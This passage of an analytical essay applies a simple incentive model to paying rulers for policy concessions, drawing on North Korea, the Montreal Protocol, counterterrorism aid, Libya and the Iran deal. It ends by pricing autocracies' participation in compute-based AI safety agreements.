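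The negotiators spent months on the order of events. International inspectors wanted to visit two sites to find out how much plutonium North Korea had already made. North Korea did not want to give up this uncertainty, which was part of its bargaining power, until the reactors were well under way. American law forbade the delivery of nuclear components to a country that was not cooperating with the inspectors. They settled on a sequence in which each side's most costly steps came at about the same time:

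| Stage of the new reactors | What North Korea had to do |
|---|---|
| Oil deliveries begin and the consortium is set up | Freeze its reactors and its extraction plant |
| Much of the first reactor is built, but without its nuclear parts | Open its past plutonium production to full inspection |
| Nuclear parts arrive for the first reactor | Send its 8,000 used fuel rods abroad |
| The first reactor is finished and work proceeds on the second | Dismantle the old reactors and the extraction plant |

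South Korea objected to the delay in inspections, according to *Lessons From The Agreed Framework* (2004) by Wit, Poneman and Gallucci, three former American officials, one of whom led the negotiations. The United States went ahead because it cared most about stopping the production of more plutonium.

North Korea froze the plants, and an American-funded team sealed the used fuel in containers between 1996 and 2000, but the payments fell behind. Republicans won control of Congress within weeks of the signing and denounced the deal as appeasement. The Clinton administration expected Congress to refuse to pay for the reactors, so it asked South Korea and Japan to pay instead. Workers did not begin clearing the site until 1996. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* says that workers poured the first concrete for a reactor in August 2002 and that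 the reactor could not have started operating before 2008. Some of the oil came late, and the United States kept most of its sanctions until June 2000.

Delay reduces the value of a payment even if the ruler is certain it will come. If North Korea's leader had a δ of 0.8, a reactor due in nine years would have been worth 13 percent of its full value to him in 1994, and one due in fourteen years only 4 percent. The oil was a much smaller payment, but it was the only one that arrived regularly and the only one the United States could quickly stop.

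In 1997 North Korea threatened to break the agreement. Soon afterwards, according to the History News Network's *Did the United States Break the Agreed Framework?*, it began trying to acquire the technology to enrich uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. An Arms Control Association article recounts that in 2002 American intelligence concluded that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. American officials confronted North Korea that October and announced that it had admitted having an enrichment programme. North Korea at first denied having said so. The consortium stopped the oil in November. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

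President George W. Bush said that the United States had honoured its side of the agreement and North Korea had not. The Agreed Framework mostly concerned plutonium, but it also required North Korea to take steps to carry out a 1992 declaration in which the two Koreas had renounced uranium enrichment, so a secret enrichment programme of any size was a breach. In *Did North Korea Cheat?*, Harrison (2005) argues that the Bush administration misrepresented the evidence for such a programme. Some officials were glad to have a reason to leave the agreement. John Bolton, who was responsible for arms control at the State Department, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for".

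The opposing account is that the United States got what it most wanted at the start and then failed to deliver what it had promised. The History News Network article blames Congress and both presidents, and reports that some American officials reassured critics that North Korea would collapse before the United States had to keep its promises. Such reassurances would have given a North Korean leader good reason to keep another route to a bomb open.

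Lawrence thinks North Korea wanted the light-water reactors because they would tie the United States to a lasting relationship, and rejects the idea that they were a payment. North Korea made them one of its main demands even though coal or oil power stations would have been quicker and cheaper to build and would have suited its electricity grid better. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes before a reactor produces any electricity, so whoever builds one has a strong interest in seeing it run. The wish for a lasting relationship would also explain why North Korea risked the whole deal over whether the reactors would count as American or South Korean. The United States left its allies to pay for the reactors, so it had little to lose when it withdrew from the deal.

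This explains the choice of reactor better than the other two accounts do. But Lawrence's main evidence about North Korea's behaviour is that its nuclear activities rose and fell with the progress of the reactor project, and a ruler simply responding to late payment would behave the same way. In either case, a payer should put her own money in early, in a form she would lose by leaving.

The detection lag, L, also partly explains what happened. Inspectors lived next to the frozen plants and satellites monitored the sites, so L was close to zero, and the freeze held for eight years. Enrichment is much easier to hide, and about five years passed between its apparent start and the American accusation. With δ at 0.8, a five-year lag triples the payment needed to prevent cheating. North Korea kept to the freeze while breaking the part of the bargain that others could not see. Its resentment of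 the delays cannot by itself explain this difference, because an aggrieved government could also have restarted the reactor.

The payer got substantial limits on North Korea's nuclear programme before the deal collapsed. Many people overlook this when they conclude from the collapse that no agreement can restrain the programme, a view that Aoki (2018) discusses in *The Domestic Politics of Implementation*. The Carnegie Endowment (1998) described the freeze of the known programme as a success. The two larger reactors were in ruins by the time the deal collapsed, and Lawrence calculates that North Korea had given up more than 98 percent of the plutonium capacity it had been building. Thomas Hubbard, an American diplomat who took part in the talks, estimated in 2003 that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons.

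The end of the deal also shows why payers hesitate to carry out their threats. The United States stopped the oil because of the enrichment programme, and so lost the plutonium freeze, which was still working. Permanent punishment is easy to model, but a payer who has bought several concessions may do better with smaller penalties that preserve the concessions the ruler is still honouring. She would have to specify these penalties in advance, because otherwise the ruler would expect her to forgive him.

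### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

Cheating is easier to detect if it leaves traces outside the country. In 1999 the Montreal Protocol's fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) factories. CFCs were the main group of chemicals the treaty was phasing out. The fund paid in yearly instalments, and the World Bank, which managed the programme, checked that production was falling as agreed. China ended production in 2007, more than two years before the deadline for developing countries.

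CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, lasts for about fifty years in the atmosphere. Scientists know roughly how fast it breaks down, so they can work out the world's emissions from the concentration in the air:

emissions = change in the amount in the atmosphere + amount that broke down

Suppose the atmosphere contains 5 million tonnes of a gas, and 2 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, people must have released 60,000. Old foam and refrigerators keep leaking the gas for decades after production ends, but these emissions should decline slowly.

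In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had risen by roughly 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although governments were reporting almost no production. The global average did not show where the emissions came from. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, and weather models that traced where the air had come from. They found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam manufacturers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

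The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal producers and promised better monitoring. By 2019 global emissions were about 18,000 tonnes a year below their average for 2014 to 2018, and those from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

The detection lag in this case was about five years, much the same as for North Korea's enrichment programme. Part of the delay arose because a small change in emissions takes time to show up in the global concentration, and scientists had to rule out natural changes in air movement. Few stations were close enough to locate a source, and the second study was possible only because some happened to be downwind of eastern China. More stations would have shortened the lag and cost little compared with the payments. Not every agreement can rely on such evidence, since some activities, such as training an AI model, leave no chemical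 in the air.

It is less clear that the threat to withhold money stopped the cheating. The fund had paid to close the CFC factories years earlier and could not easily get the money back. But it could withhold other payments, because in 2013 it had approved up to $385 million for China to stop making a later group of chemicals, the hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). China also had its reputation to consider, and the illegal producers seem to have been private businesses that its government had little reason to protect. A model in which the ruler decides whether to cheat does not fit this case well. A ruler may intend to comply but fail to control his country's factories, and then a payer achieves more by helping him find the offenders than by punishing him.

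### Payments that reward keeping the problem alive

Payment can also fail without any cheating if it lasts only as long as the problem it is meant to solve. Suppose a ruler receives $50 million a year to fight a terrorist group, and the aid will stop once the group is defeated. If his δ is 0.8, the payments he would lose from next year onwards are worth $200 million to him today. Unless he values defeating the group more than that, he does better to keep fighting without winning. Patience strengthens this incentive, although it makes ordinary cheating less attractive. For a ruler whose δ is 0.5, the lost payments are worth only $50 million.

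Yemen's president, Ali Abdullah Saleh, seems to have understood this. Political Violence at a Glance's *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (2015) suggests that he learned from American aid cuts in 2005 that without al-Qaeda the United States would see Yemen as just another poor country. Several suspicious prison escapes and an amnesty for some al-Qaeda leaders followed, and the group's Yemeni branch revived. After the branch tried to bomb American airliners in 2009 and 2010, a Yemeni official called the planned attacks "a blessing for us". The article describes Pakistan's relations with the Haqqani network, a militant group on the Afghan border, as similar insurance against an American departure.

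These cases depend on guesses about what the two governments intended, but a wider pattern in the data is consistent with them. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation* (2014) finds that American aid can reduce terrorist activity in countries without a foreign rival but is associated with more of it in countries that have one. It suggests that a government facing a rival would rather spend the money on arming against that rival, so it needs the terrorist threat to continue to keep receiving aid. Pakistan, with its long conflict with India, is an obvious example. The association may also arise because aid goes to countries with rivals that were about to suffer more terrorism anyway, which a statistical study can only partly rule out.

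A payer can get poor results even from a good bargain. In 2026 Brekhov offered another explanation for why recipients of more military aid tend to cooperate less. In this model, the aid also serves as insurance, steadying the recipient's income when its own resources run short. Governments in trouble therefore receive more money and do less in return. When the two countries' interests conflict, even the best available agreement lets the recipient divert some of the aid. This could explain Pakistan and Yemen as well as deliberate failure does. A payer cannot easily tell the two apart, because a ruler who wants more money has reason to claim that he is in trouble.

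Tying aid to a more public commitment may help. *Foreign aid and transnational terrorism* (Pascoe, 2026) finds that countries that ratify United Nations counterterrorism conventions receive more aid, and that aid to them is more effective against terrorism. Pascoe's explanation is that aid informally enforces the conventions. However, governments that already intend to fight terrorism may be the most willing to ratify, so the treaties may explain only part of these differences.

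The clearest case of payment for a problem involved HFC-23, a waste gas that factories produce when they make HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. Each tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, by the measure then in use. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could burn the gas and sell carbon credits for the reduction to companies and governments in rich countries. Michael Wara estimated in 2007 that the credits would cost buyers about 4.7 billion euros, while the equipment and its operation would cost less than 100 million.

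A factory making one tonne of refrigerant might also produce 30 kilograms of HFC-23 as waste, which earned about 350 credits. At 10 euros each, these brought in 3,500 euros, roughly twice what the refrigerant sold for. A factory could therefore profit by making refrigerant that nobody needed, or by running its equipment badly so that it produced more waste.

The scheme's designers anticipated some of this, so they excluded new factories and limited each plant's credits to its past production, though a plant could still raise its output to the limit. Russia ran similar projects with weaker safeguards. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found in 2015 that factories there had increased their waste gases to unprecedented levels once they could earn credits from them. The European Union, the main buyer, stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

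Factories then had no incentive to produce extra waste, but they were also no longer paid to burn it. China and India later reported large reductions in emissions. In 2020 Kieran Stanley and colleagues, using atmospheric measurements, found that global emissions had instead reached a record of about 15,900 tonnes in 2018. The measurements show that burning the gas had not become routine, though not how much of the emissions came from factories that had once earned credits.

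A payer could have avoided both problems by paying for the equipment and its running costs, with a small margin, for as long as the factory burned all its waste. The same principle applies to paying a ruler to prevent attacks by a terrorist group. Aid gives him a reason to prevent them if it continues through every year without attacks, but it rewards him for failure if it rises with the number of attacks. The payer must then keep spending money on a threat that her voters may no longer notice.

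## When the ruler falls or the payer stops paying

Yearly payments may have to continue long after the leaders who agreed to them have left office. A new ruler may refuse to honour the concession, and a new government in the payer's country may refuse to pay for it. Either refusal can end a bargain that both original leaders meant to keep.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

The earlier compliance condition assumed that a payer who catches a ruler cheating stops paying for good. In *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, McGillivray and Smith (2005) instead modelled governments that refuse to cooperate while the leader who cheated is in office but don't hold the cheating against a successor.

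This gives citizens a reason to remove a leader who cheats, because the punishment ends when the leader leaves and they recover the lost cooperation. Replacing the leader would gain them nothing if the punishment continued under any successor. In the model, citizens remove the leader whenever the benefit of cooperation outweighs the burden of removal. A leader who is easy to replace therefore risks losing office by cheating, so other governments can trust that leader with a more demanding agreement.

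Let h be the yearly value to a leader of holding office, apart from the deal, and x the chance that she loses office for good if the payer catches her. The compliance condition becomes:

a ≥ c/δ^L − xh

The ruler must still receive at least c, the cost of her concession, or she would not have agreed to the deal. With δ at 0.8 and a one-year detection lag, a concession that costs $50 million a year requires a payment of $62.5 million if cheating does not put her office at risk. If her office is worth $40 million a year and cheating carries a one in three chance of losing it, the payer can offer the minimum of $50 million. If the chance is one in fifty, the payment falls only to $61.7 million.

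A small-coalition ruler probably has a low chance of losing power over a lost deal. In the case of the ruler with 1,000 supporters and a selectorate of a million, each supporter receives about $20,000 a year and has one chance in a thousand of a place under the next ruler. If the payer paid the minimum price, losing the deal leaves these supporters no worse off, because they also escape the concession. Even if the deal had left each of them $5,000 a year better off, deserting the ruler would mean giving up $20,000 a year for a tiny chance of getting it back. Citizens outside the coalition may miss the deal much more, but the ruler does not need their support.

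Alastair Smith was more optimistic in the Hoover Institution's *Personalizing Crises*, an essay written after the Kosovo war of 1999. He argued that before bombing Yugoslavia, NATO should have announced that it would isolate the country for as long as Slobodan Milošević governed it. The announcement would have given people a reason to remove Milošević and could have helped them act at the same time, since people are reluctant to protest alone. Milošević fell in October 2000 after losing an election and trying to stay on. Saddam Hussein, Smith's other main example, survived almost thirteen years of sanctions until the United States invaded. Milošević needed votes, unlike Saddam, which may explain the different outcomes, though two cases cannot settle much.

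The clean record helps a payer even if her threat cannot bring the ruler down. If she promises to resume the deal with his successor, she may still recover the concession.

### Whether commitments outlast a ruler

A successor is more likely to change course if he relies on different social groups for support than his predecessor did. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested whether countries were more likely to end bilateral alliances before the scheduled date after such a change, using alliances from 1919 to 2001. Early endings were associated with a change in the leader's supporters in nondemocracies but not in democracies.

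In *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change*, Mattes, Leeds and Carroll (2015) found a similar pattern in General Assembly votes, which a new government can change at once. This suggests that the legal force of alliances may not be the only reason democracies keep them. Voting patterns changed when a new leader had different supporters, especially in nondemocracies. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) found that democracies were also steadier on sanctions, but not on trade, where both kinds of government tended to change policy when the leader's supporters changed. Mattes (2023) says in an interview, *Book Talk*, that the sanctions result appears only when the United States, a very steady user of sanctions, is left out.

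Mattes gives two reasons for the difference. Legislatures, courts and officials can block a democratic leader who wants to change policy. She also may not want to change it much, because large coalitions like hers tend to overlap with their predecessors'. If two successive leaders each draw on a random half of the population, half of the second leader's supporters also backed the first. If two autocrats each pick 1,000 supporters at random from a million people, they will on average have one supporter in common. Real autocrats do not choose at random, however, and a son who inherits his father's generals may change policy very little.

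When a new ruler brings a new coalition to power, the price of a concession changes, because the concession may hurt the new ruler's supporters more than it hurt the last ruler's, or not hurt them at all. *Country or leader?* (2012) finds that between 1985 and 2008 governments with new rulers voted more often with the United States on important General Assembly resolutions, but not reliably on others, and concludes that they were probably seeking material gain. A change of ruler can therefore bring in someone newly willing to sell concessions, as well as end an old deal.

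A payer also cannot count on a country's dependence to keep its policy from changing. *International Constraints, Political Turnover, and Voting Consistency in the United Nations* tested whether economic dependence and other outside pressures limit what new leaders change. The effect of turnover persisted across a wide range of international conditions, according to Old Dominion University.

Democracies may keep an agreement in name without doing what it requires. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) looked at whether countries intervened to help their allies rather than at how long their alliances lasted. They argue that organised interests and the regular turnover of governments can make democracies less dependable. A democratic payer could likewise leave a deal in force but fall behind on payments.

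### How a payer comes to depend on the ruler

If the concession may disappear with the ruler, the payer has a reason to keep him in office. Suppose the concession is worth $1 billion a year to her and there is a 50% chance that a successor would end it. The ruler's fall would then cost her $500 million a year on average, giving her a strong motive to overlook a rigged election or send him more money in a crisis.

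Aid seems able to help a ruler stay in power, although studies disagree about when. Licht (2010), in *Coming into Money*, analysed 4,692 years of individual leaders' tenure between 1960 and 2001. Donors tend to help leaders who are in danger of losing power, which can make aid look useless or even harmful, so Licht estimated jointly who received aid and who stayed in office. Autocrats benefited more from aid the longer they had been in office, because their coalitions had become firmer. Aid destabilised autocrats without firm coalitions, perhaps because it made their office more valuable to rivals. Democratic leaders benefited most just after taking office.

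Kono and Montinola (2009), in *Does Foreign Aid Support Autocrats, Democrats, or Both?*, also found that continued aid helps autocrats more than democrats in the long run, and suggested that autocrats save it for bad times. But The National Interest's *The Political Roots of Poverty* reports that aid matters most early in an autocrat's tenure, before he is secure in office. It estimates that the average amount of aid may raise a poorly performing autocrat's chances of political survival by 30 percent or more. Licht's method better accounts for donors choosing leaders who are already in trouble.

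If Licht is right, paying a new autocrat may help to bring him down. His short horizon already makes him expensive to keep from cheating. If his chance of surviving each year is 70 percent instead of 90 percent, his δ falls from 0.8 to about 0.62, and the payment needed when cheating takes three years to detect rises from $98 million a year to about $207 million.

A long-established ruler is more likely to keep an agreement, but paying him may help him resist his own population. *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* finds that rulers with aid or income from natural resources are the best equipped to survive revolutionary threats. In Bermeo's model, donors give strategically important autocrats more of the aid that is easily put to other uses, which is the most useful kind for staying in power. The payer's dependence on a ruler also undermines leader-specific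 punishment, because a ruler who knows the payer fears his fall will not believe a threat to cut off payments until he leaves office.

### Why promised money does not arrive

Rulers have reason to distrust payers as well. Haley Swedlund interviewed more than 150 officials from donor agencies and governments in Ghana, Uganda, Rwanda and Tanzania. Writing for AidData, she describes broken promises on both sides. President Museveni of Uganda repeatedly promised donors he would stop creating new districts, but kept creating them when it suited him. Donors broke promises after the 2008 financial crisis, when national parliaments cut aid budgets and forced agencies to withdraw pledges. The officials who negotiate aid do not control the aid budget, so they can make promises in good faith that their governments later break.

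In the working paper *Commitment Problems and the Audience Costs of Free Aid*, O'Brien-Udry (2019) compared the aid donors committed with the aid they paid out in about 822,000 project records from 1947 to 2013. The gap was about $155,000 larger per project for each extra point the recipient scored on a standard index of autocracy. This is only a correlation, and a weak one, since regime type and donor type together explain 0.2 percent of the variation in the gaps. Almost three quarters of the records also list no commitment, which O'Brien-Udry counted as zero. Without those records, the pattern holds for aid from individual governments but reverses for aid from multilateral organisations.

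A donor may also withhold money because the autocrat broke the agreement, and researchers cannot tell from the records whether this happened or the donor broke its promise. O'Brien-Udry suggests a third possibility, that democratic leaders avoid unreliable donors because voters blame the leaders when a project falls through. Kosovo's government spent more than a decade promising a coal power plant with World Bank support, and signed a contract with a private builder in 2017. The Bank withdrew its support the following year. A cancelled power plant might do an autocrat little harm, but if the money was meant for his generals, he would be in more danger than an elected leader.

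A ruler will demand more if he thinks the payer may quit. Suppose she has a 10 percent chance of quitting each year, and he can resume the forbidden activity when she does. His effective δ falls from 0.8 to 0.72, so with a three-year detection lag the required annual payment rises from $98 million to $134 million. If the concession is irreversible, he keeps bearing its cost after the payments stop. Even with no chance to cheat, he would then need at least $70 million a year for a concession that costs him $50 million a year.

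The United States recently gave rulers a reason to make this calculation. On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a freeze on foreign aid, and in March the government cancelled 83 percent of USAID's programmes. The agency closed on 1 July. The cuts were not a punishment for recipients' conduct, and governments lost money whether or not they had kept their promises. But the United States exempted military aid to Egypt and Israel from the initial freeze, which fits the view that payers protect aid when it buys something they value.

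USAID spent most of its money on health, food and development through contractors and charities, so its closure probably hurt patients much more than rulers' supporters. Meyer and Wesseler's simulation of the closure implies that rulers also lost bargaining power with China, but this is a prediction based on Cold War behaviour, not a measurement of what happened afterwards.

### Libya's disarmament and the fall of Gaddafi

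In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. His government had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March, and in October the two countries had arranged the seizure of a shipment of uranium centrifuge parts. By the end of January 2004 an American aircraft had taken the most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents to Tennessee.

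Gaddafi's reward was mostly sanctions relief and recognition. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. He thought this was too little and too slow. In November 2009 Libya held up a shipment of highly enriched uranium bound for Russia, then released it a month later. He had also kept back some shells filled with mustard agent, which inspectors learned about after his fall.

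Libyans rebelled against Gaddafi in February 2011. In March the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and a NATO air campaign that included Britain and the United States helped the rebels win. The rebels killed Gaddafi in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called the disarmament deal a trick to leave Libya defenceless.

As a payment for policy, the bargain worked fairly well. Both sides did most of what they had promised, and the concession outlasted the ruler, whose successors declared the hidden shells and had them destroyed. Research on turnover would not lead one to expect this of an autocracy. But a concession depends less on who governs next when it is hard to reverse, and the nuclear equipment had left the country. The new government also wanted Western help.

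The deal failed to protect Gaddafi. Britain and the United States had given him reason to think they no longer wanted to overthrow him, but no treaty obliged them to defend him or to stay out of a civil war. It is uncertain whether the weapons would have saved him. Libya was still far from a bomb in 2003, and the chemical weapons he had kept did not deter NATO. Other rulers may still ask for more money to cover the risk of disarming. Suppose disarming makes a ruler more likely to fall, which lowers his δ from 0.8 to 0.78. If he keeps $80 million a year from his budget, as in the earlier example, he needs another $8 million a year to make up for the risk, on top of compensation for his supporters.

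A written guarantee might have covered a foreign invasion, but Gaddafi needed foreign governments to stay out while he crushed a revolt. Democratic leaders can hardly promise that in public, and he would have been unwise to believe such a promise.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In the Iranian case, the payer changed while the ruler stayed in power. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to remove about two thirds of its centrifuges and, for fifteen years, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent. Iran had to act first, and it shipped out about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The other governments lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, after inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the agreed steps.

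The payers had good protection against cheating. Inspectors had continuous access to the declared enrichment sites, and any of the payers could start snapback, a procedure that would restore UN sanctions and could not be vetoed. Iran's only comparable protection was that it could start enriching again.

President Barack Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, because he had no prospect of winning a two-thirds majority. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel it "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles, and that Iran was using the money to support armed groups abroad. Many critics shared these objections, which were about the agreement's terms rather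 than Iran's compliance.

The American sanctions also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran, so the European governments could not keep up the payment alone. Iranian oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day to less than half a million. Britain, France and Germany set up a channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, apparently hoping for relief, and then exceeded them step by step. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it, and American negotiators said they could not give one.

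Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of talks. American aircraft then bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions in September. In February 2026, during new talks, the United States and Israel began a much larger attack and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

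In 2018 the payer stopped paying even though Iran had kept its side of the agreement, and Iran's concession eventually ended too, much as a simple model of exchange predicts. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make it harder to persuade a ruler to accept a security guarantee, since a ruler who sees attacks begin during negotiations will doubt any promise of safety from the same governments. They do not show that such a guarantee failed, because the 2015 agreement contained no promise to defend Iran and had collapsed years before the bombing.

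The withdrawal from the Iran deal seems to contradict the finding that democracies keep their commitments. Mattes lists it among Trump's breaks with earlier policy, but notes that the United States stayed in NATO and that Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. Congress supported both NATO membership and the sanctions, while majorities in both houses had opposed the Iran deal, which suggests that legislatures protect only the commitments they support. Mattes also worries that polarisation will make democracies less consistent, because parties may undo a policy simply because their opponents made it.

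### Making the payer's promise more credible

One remedy is escrow, which protects both sides by having a third party hold the payer's money and release it when the other side has performed. After the bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Libya agreed to pay $10 million to the family of each of the 270 victims and placed the money in an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland. Each family would get $4 million when the UN ended its sanctions, $4 million when the United States lifted its own, and $2 million when the United States removed Libya from its terrorism list. The families received the first two payments, but the United States missed the deadline for the third step, and in 2005 Libya took back the remaining money, about $540 million. The families received the rest after a new settlement in 2008.

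Escrow fails if one side can pressure whoever holds the money. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States allowed $6 billion of Iran's oil money to move from South Korea to accounts in Qatar, where Iran could use it for food and medicine. After Hamas attacked Israel the next month, American and Qatari officials agreed to block Iran's access. A ruler would want a holder the payer can't pressure and a rule that inspectors, not governments, decide when to release the money.

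A multilateral fund protects the ruler from one payer's change of mind. If five governments contribute equally and one leaves, he loses a fifth of the money instead of all of it. But a recession can make all five cut their budgets at once, as in 2008. O'Brien-Udry also found that the gap between commitment and payment was about $6.5 million larger per project for multilateral aid than for aid from individual governments. She thinks this is because bargains with fewer parties stay closer to what each party wants. Multilateral projects may simply be bigger, which would also produce bigger gaps.

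Legislation can help if it commits the money for many years. The United States pays the Pacific island states of Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau under agreements that also give it military rights there. In 2024 Congress approved about $7.1 billion for them over twenty years, so most of the money does not depend on a new vote each year. Money approved in an ordinary yearly budget is much less secure. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved. A law would probably have made the Iran deal harder to leave, but Obama did not have the votes to pass one.

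Payment on delivery requires the ruler to trust the payer, so it works better with escrow. Suppose a ruler makes a concession that costs him $50 million and waits a year for payment. With a δ of 0.8, he needs $62.5 million if payment is certain, and $69.4 million if there is a 10 percent chance that the payer won't pay. Depositing $62.5 million in escrow at the start can save the payer $6.9 million, while tying up that money for a year at 5 percent interest costs her about $3.1 million.

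## Paying autocracies to join an AI safety agreement

An AI safety agreement could require a government to limit how its companies train AI models, let inspectors into its data centres, report dangerous incidents and control where advanced chips go. Some of these commitments would require much larger payments than others. Reporting an incident does very little harm to a ruler's supporters, while a limit on training could deprive them of a growing industry or a military advantage.

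Most proposals would limit training by compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals, which suggested thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP, above which developers would have to accept oversight. Some proposals add a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could train models, and one would ban all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Leading developers passed that level years ago and now routinely train models that the ban would cover.

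Compute is easier to police than danger because it requires physical chips, which few companies make. In training, one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors can find a building with 10,000 chips more easily than they can judge what a model might do. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, so a ruler who signs cannot know exactly what he is giving up.

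### What three kinds of autocracy would charge

Under the pricing rule, the price of an AI agreement is W × s. Nearly every autocracy has a small W, so the price varies mostly with s, the loss to each supporter. That loss depends on what the country would have done with AI if it had stayed out of the agreement.

In a poor autocracy with no AI company and no large data centre, the ruler's supporters lose little by joining. Suppose he has 1,000 key supporters, and inspections and paperwork cost each of them the equivalent of $500 a year. His minimum price is then $500,000 a year, which a payer could easily cover with cash or budget support. But the payer might get little in return, because a limit on training changes nothing in a country where nobody can afford to train a large model, just as the Kyoto Protocol's cap changed nothing in Russia.

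The purchase makes more sense as a way to stop the country from becoming a haven. A developer trying to escape the agreement might offer the ruler $50 million a year to host an unsupervised data centre. The payer would then have to beat that offer, as she would with a rival donor, and the price would rise about a hundredfold. Officials could also earn money by passing chips on to countries that cannot buy them legally. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would divert them (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). These countries have far more data centres than a poor dictatorship, but smugglers who can no longer use them will look for other routes.

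The Gulf monarchies also depend on small coalitions, but their supporters are rich. In the earlier example, compensating 1,000 supporters with incomes of $20,000 a year cost $2.2 million. If each had an income of $10 million a year, compensating them would cost $1.1 billion. Few legislatures would vote to give that much money to Gulf princes.

Access to chips and models avoids this problem, because the Gulf states have plenty of money but need American permission to buy the best American chips. Suppose permission to buy 100,000 chips lets the ruler's companies earn $1.5 billion a year after costs. The permission would then cover the minimum price, cost the payer's taxpayers nothing and bring her chipmakers a large sale. The ruler can also influence where the profits go, since members of the ruling families oversee many of the companies involved.

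China is much harder to pay because the loss to each of its leader's supporters could be enormous. This is so even though the leader needs the support of far fewer people than the Communist Party's roughly 100 million members, which in the theory should make concessions cheap. Suppose China's leaders think that falling behind the United States in AI would make the regime slightly more likely to collapse, lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.78 for everyone who depends on it. As in the example of Gaddafi's disarmament, they would each need about 10 percent more income a year to make up for the risk. If the key supporters draw $100 billion a year from their positions, that is $10 billion a year, on top of compensation for lost business. These figures are invented, but no plausible American Congress would approve a payment of that kind, and China's government could provide the money itself.

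Chips may not suit China either. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said few orders had come in because China was trying to build its own chips. Bessent had an interest in playing down what China was missing, but the small number of orders fits the theory. American export controls protect Chinese chipmakers from competition, so ending them would hurt those firms and the officials who back them. Other Chinese companies would gain, so the ruler would have to weigh one group against the other.

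A cheaper way to reduce the payment China would require is for the United States to accept the same limits. Most of China's loss from joining would come from falling behind a rival, which would not happen if American developers stopped at the same point and inspectors could confirm it. This would be an ordinary arms control agreement, and side payments would only need to cover any remaining losses.

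### Who the proposals would pay

Several proposals combine limits on AI with benefits for the countries that accept the limits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and others, 2025) lists three things that countries with advanced AI could share: resources for building AI, such as computing power and data; access to finished AI systems; and money earned from AI. The reasons for sharing include economic development, helping countries control their own technology, and winning partners for agreements on AI governance. Sharing is a side payment only when it is done for the last of these reasons.

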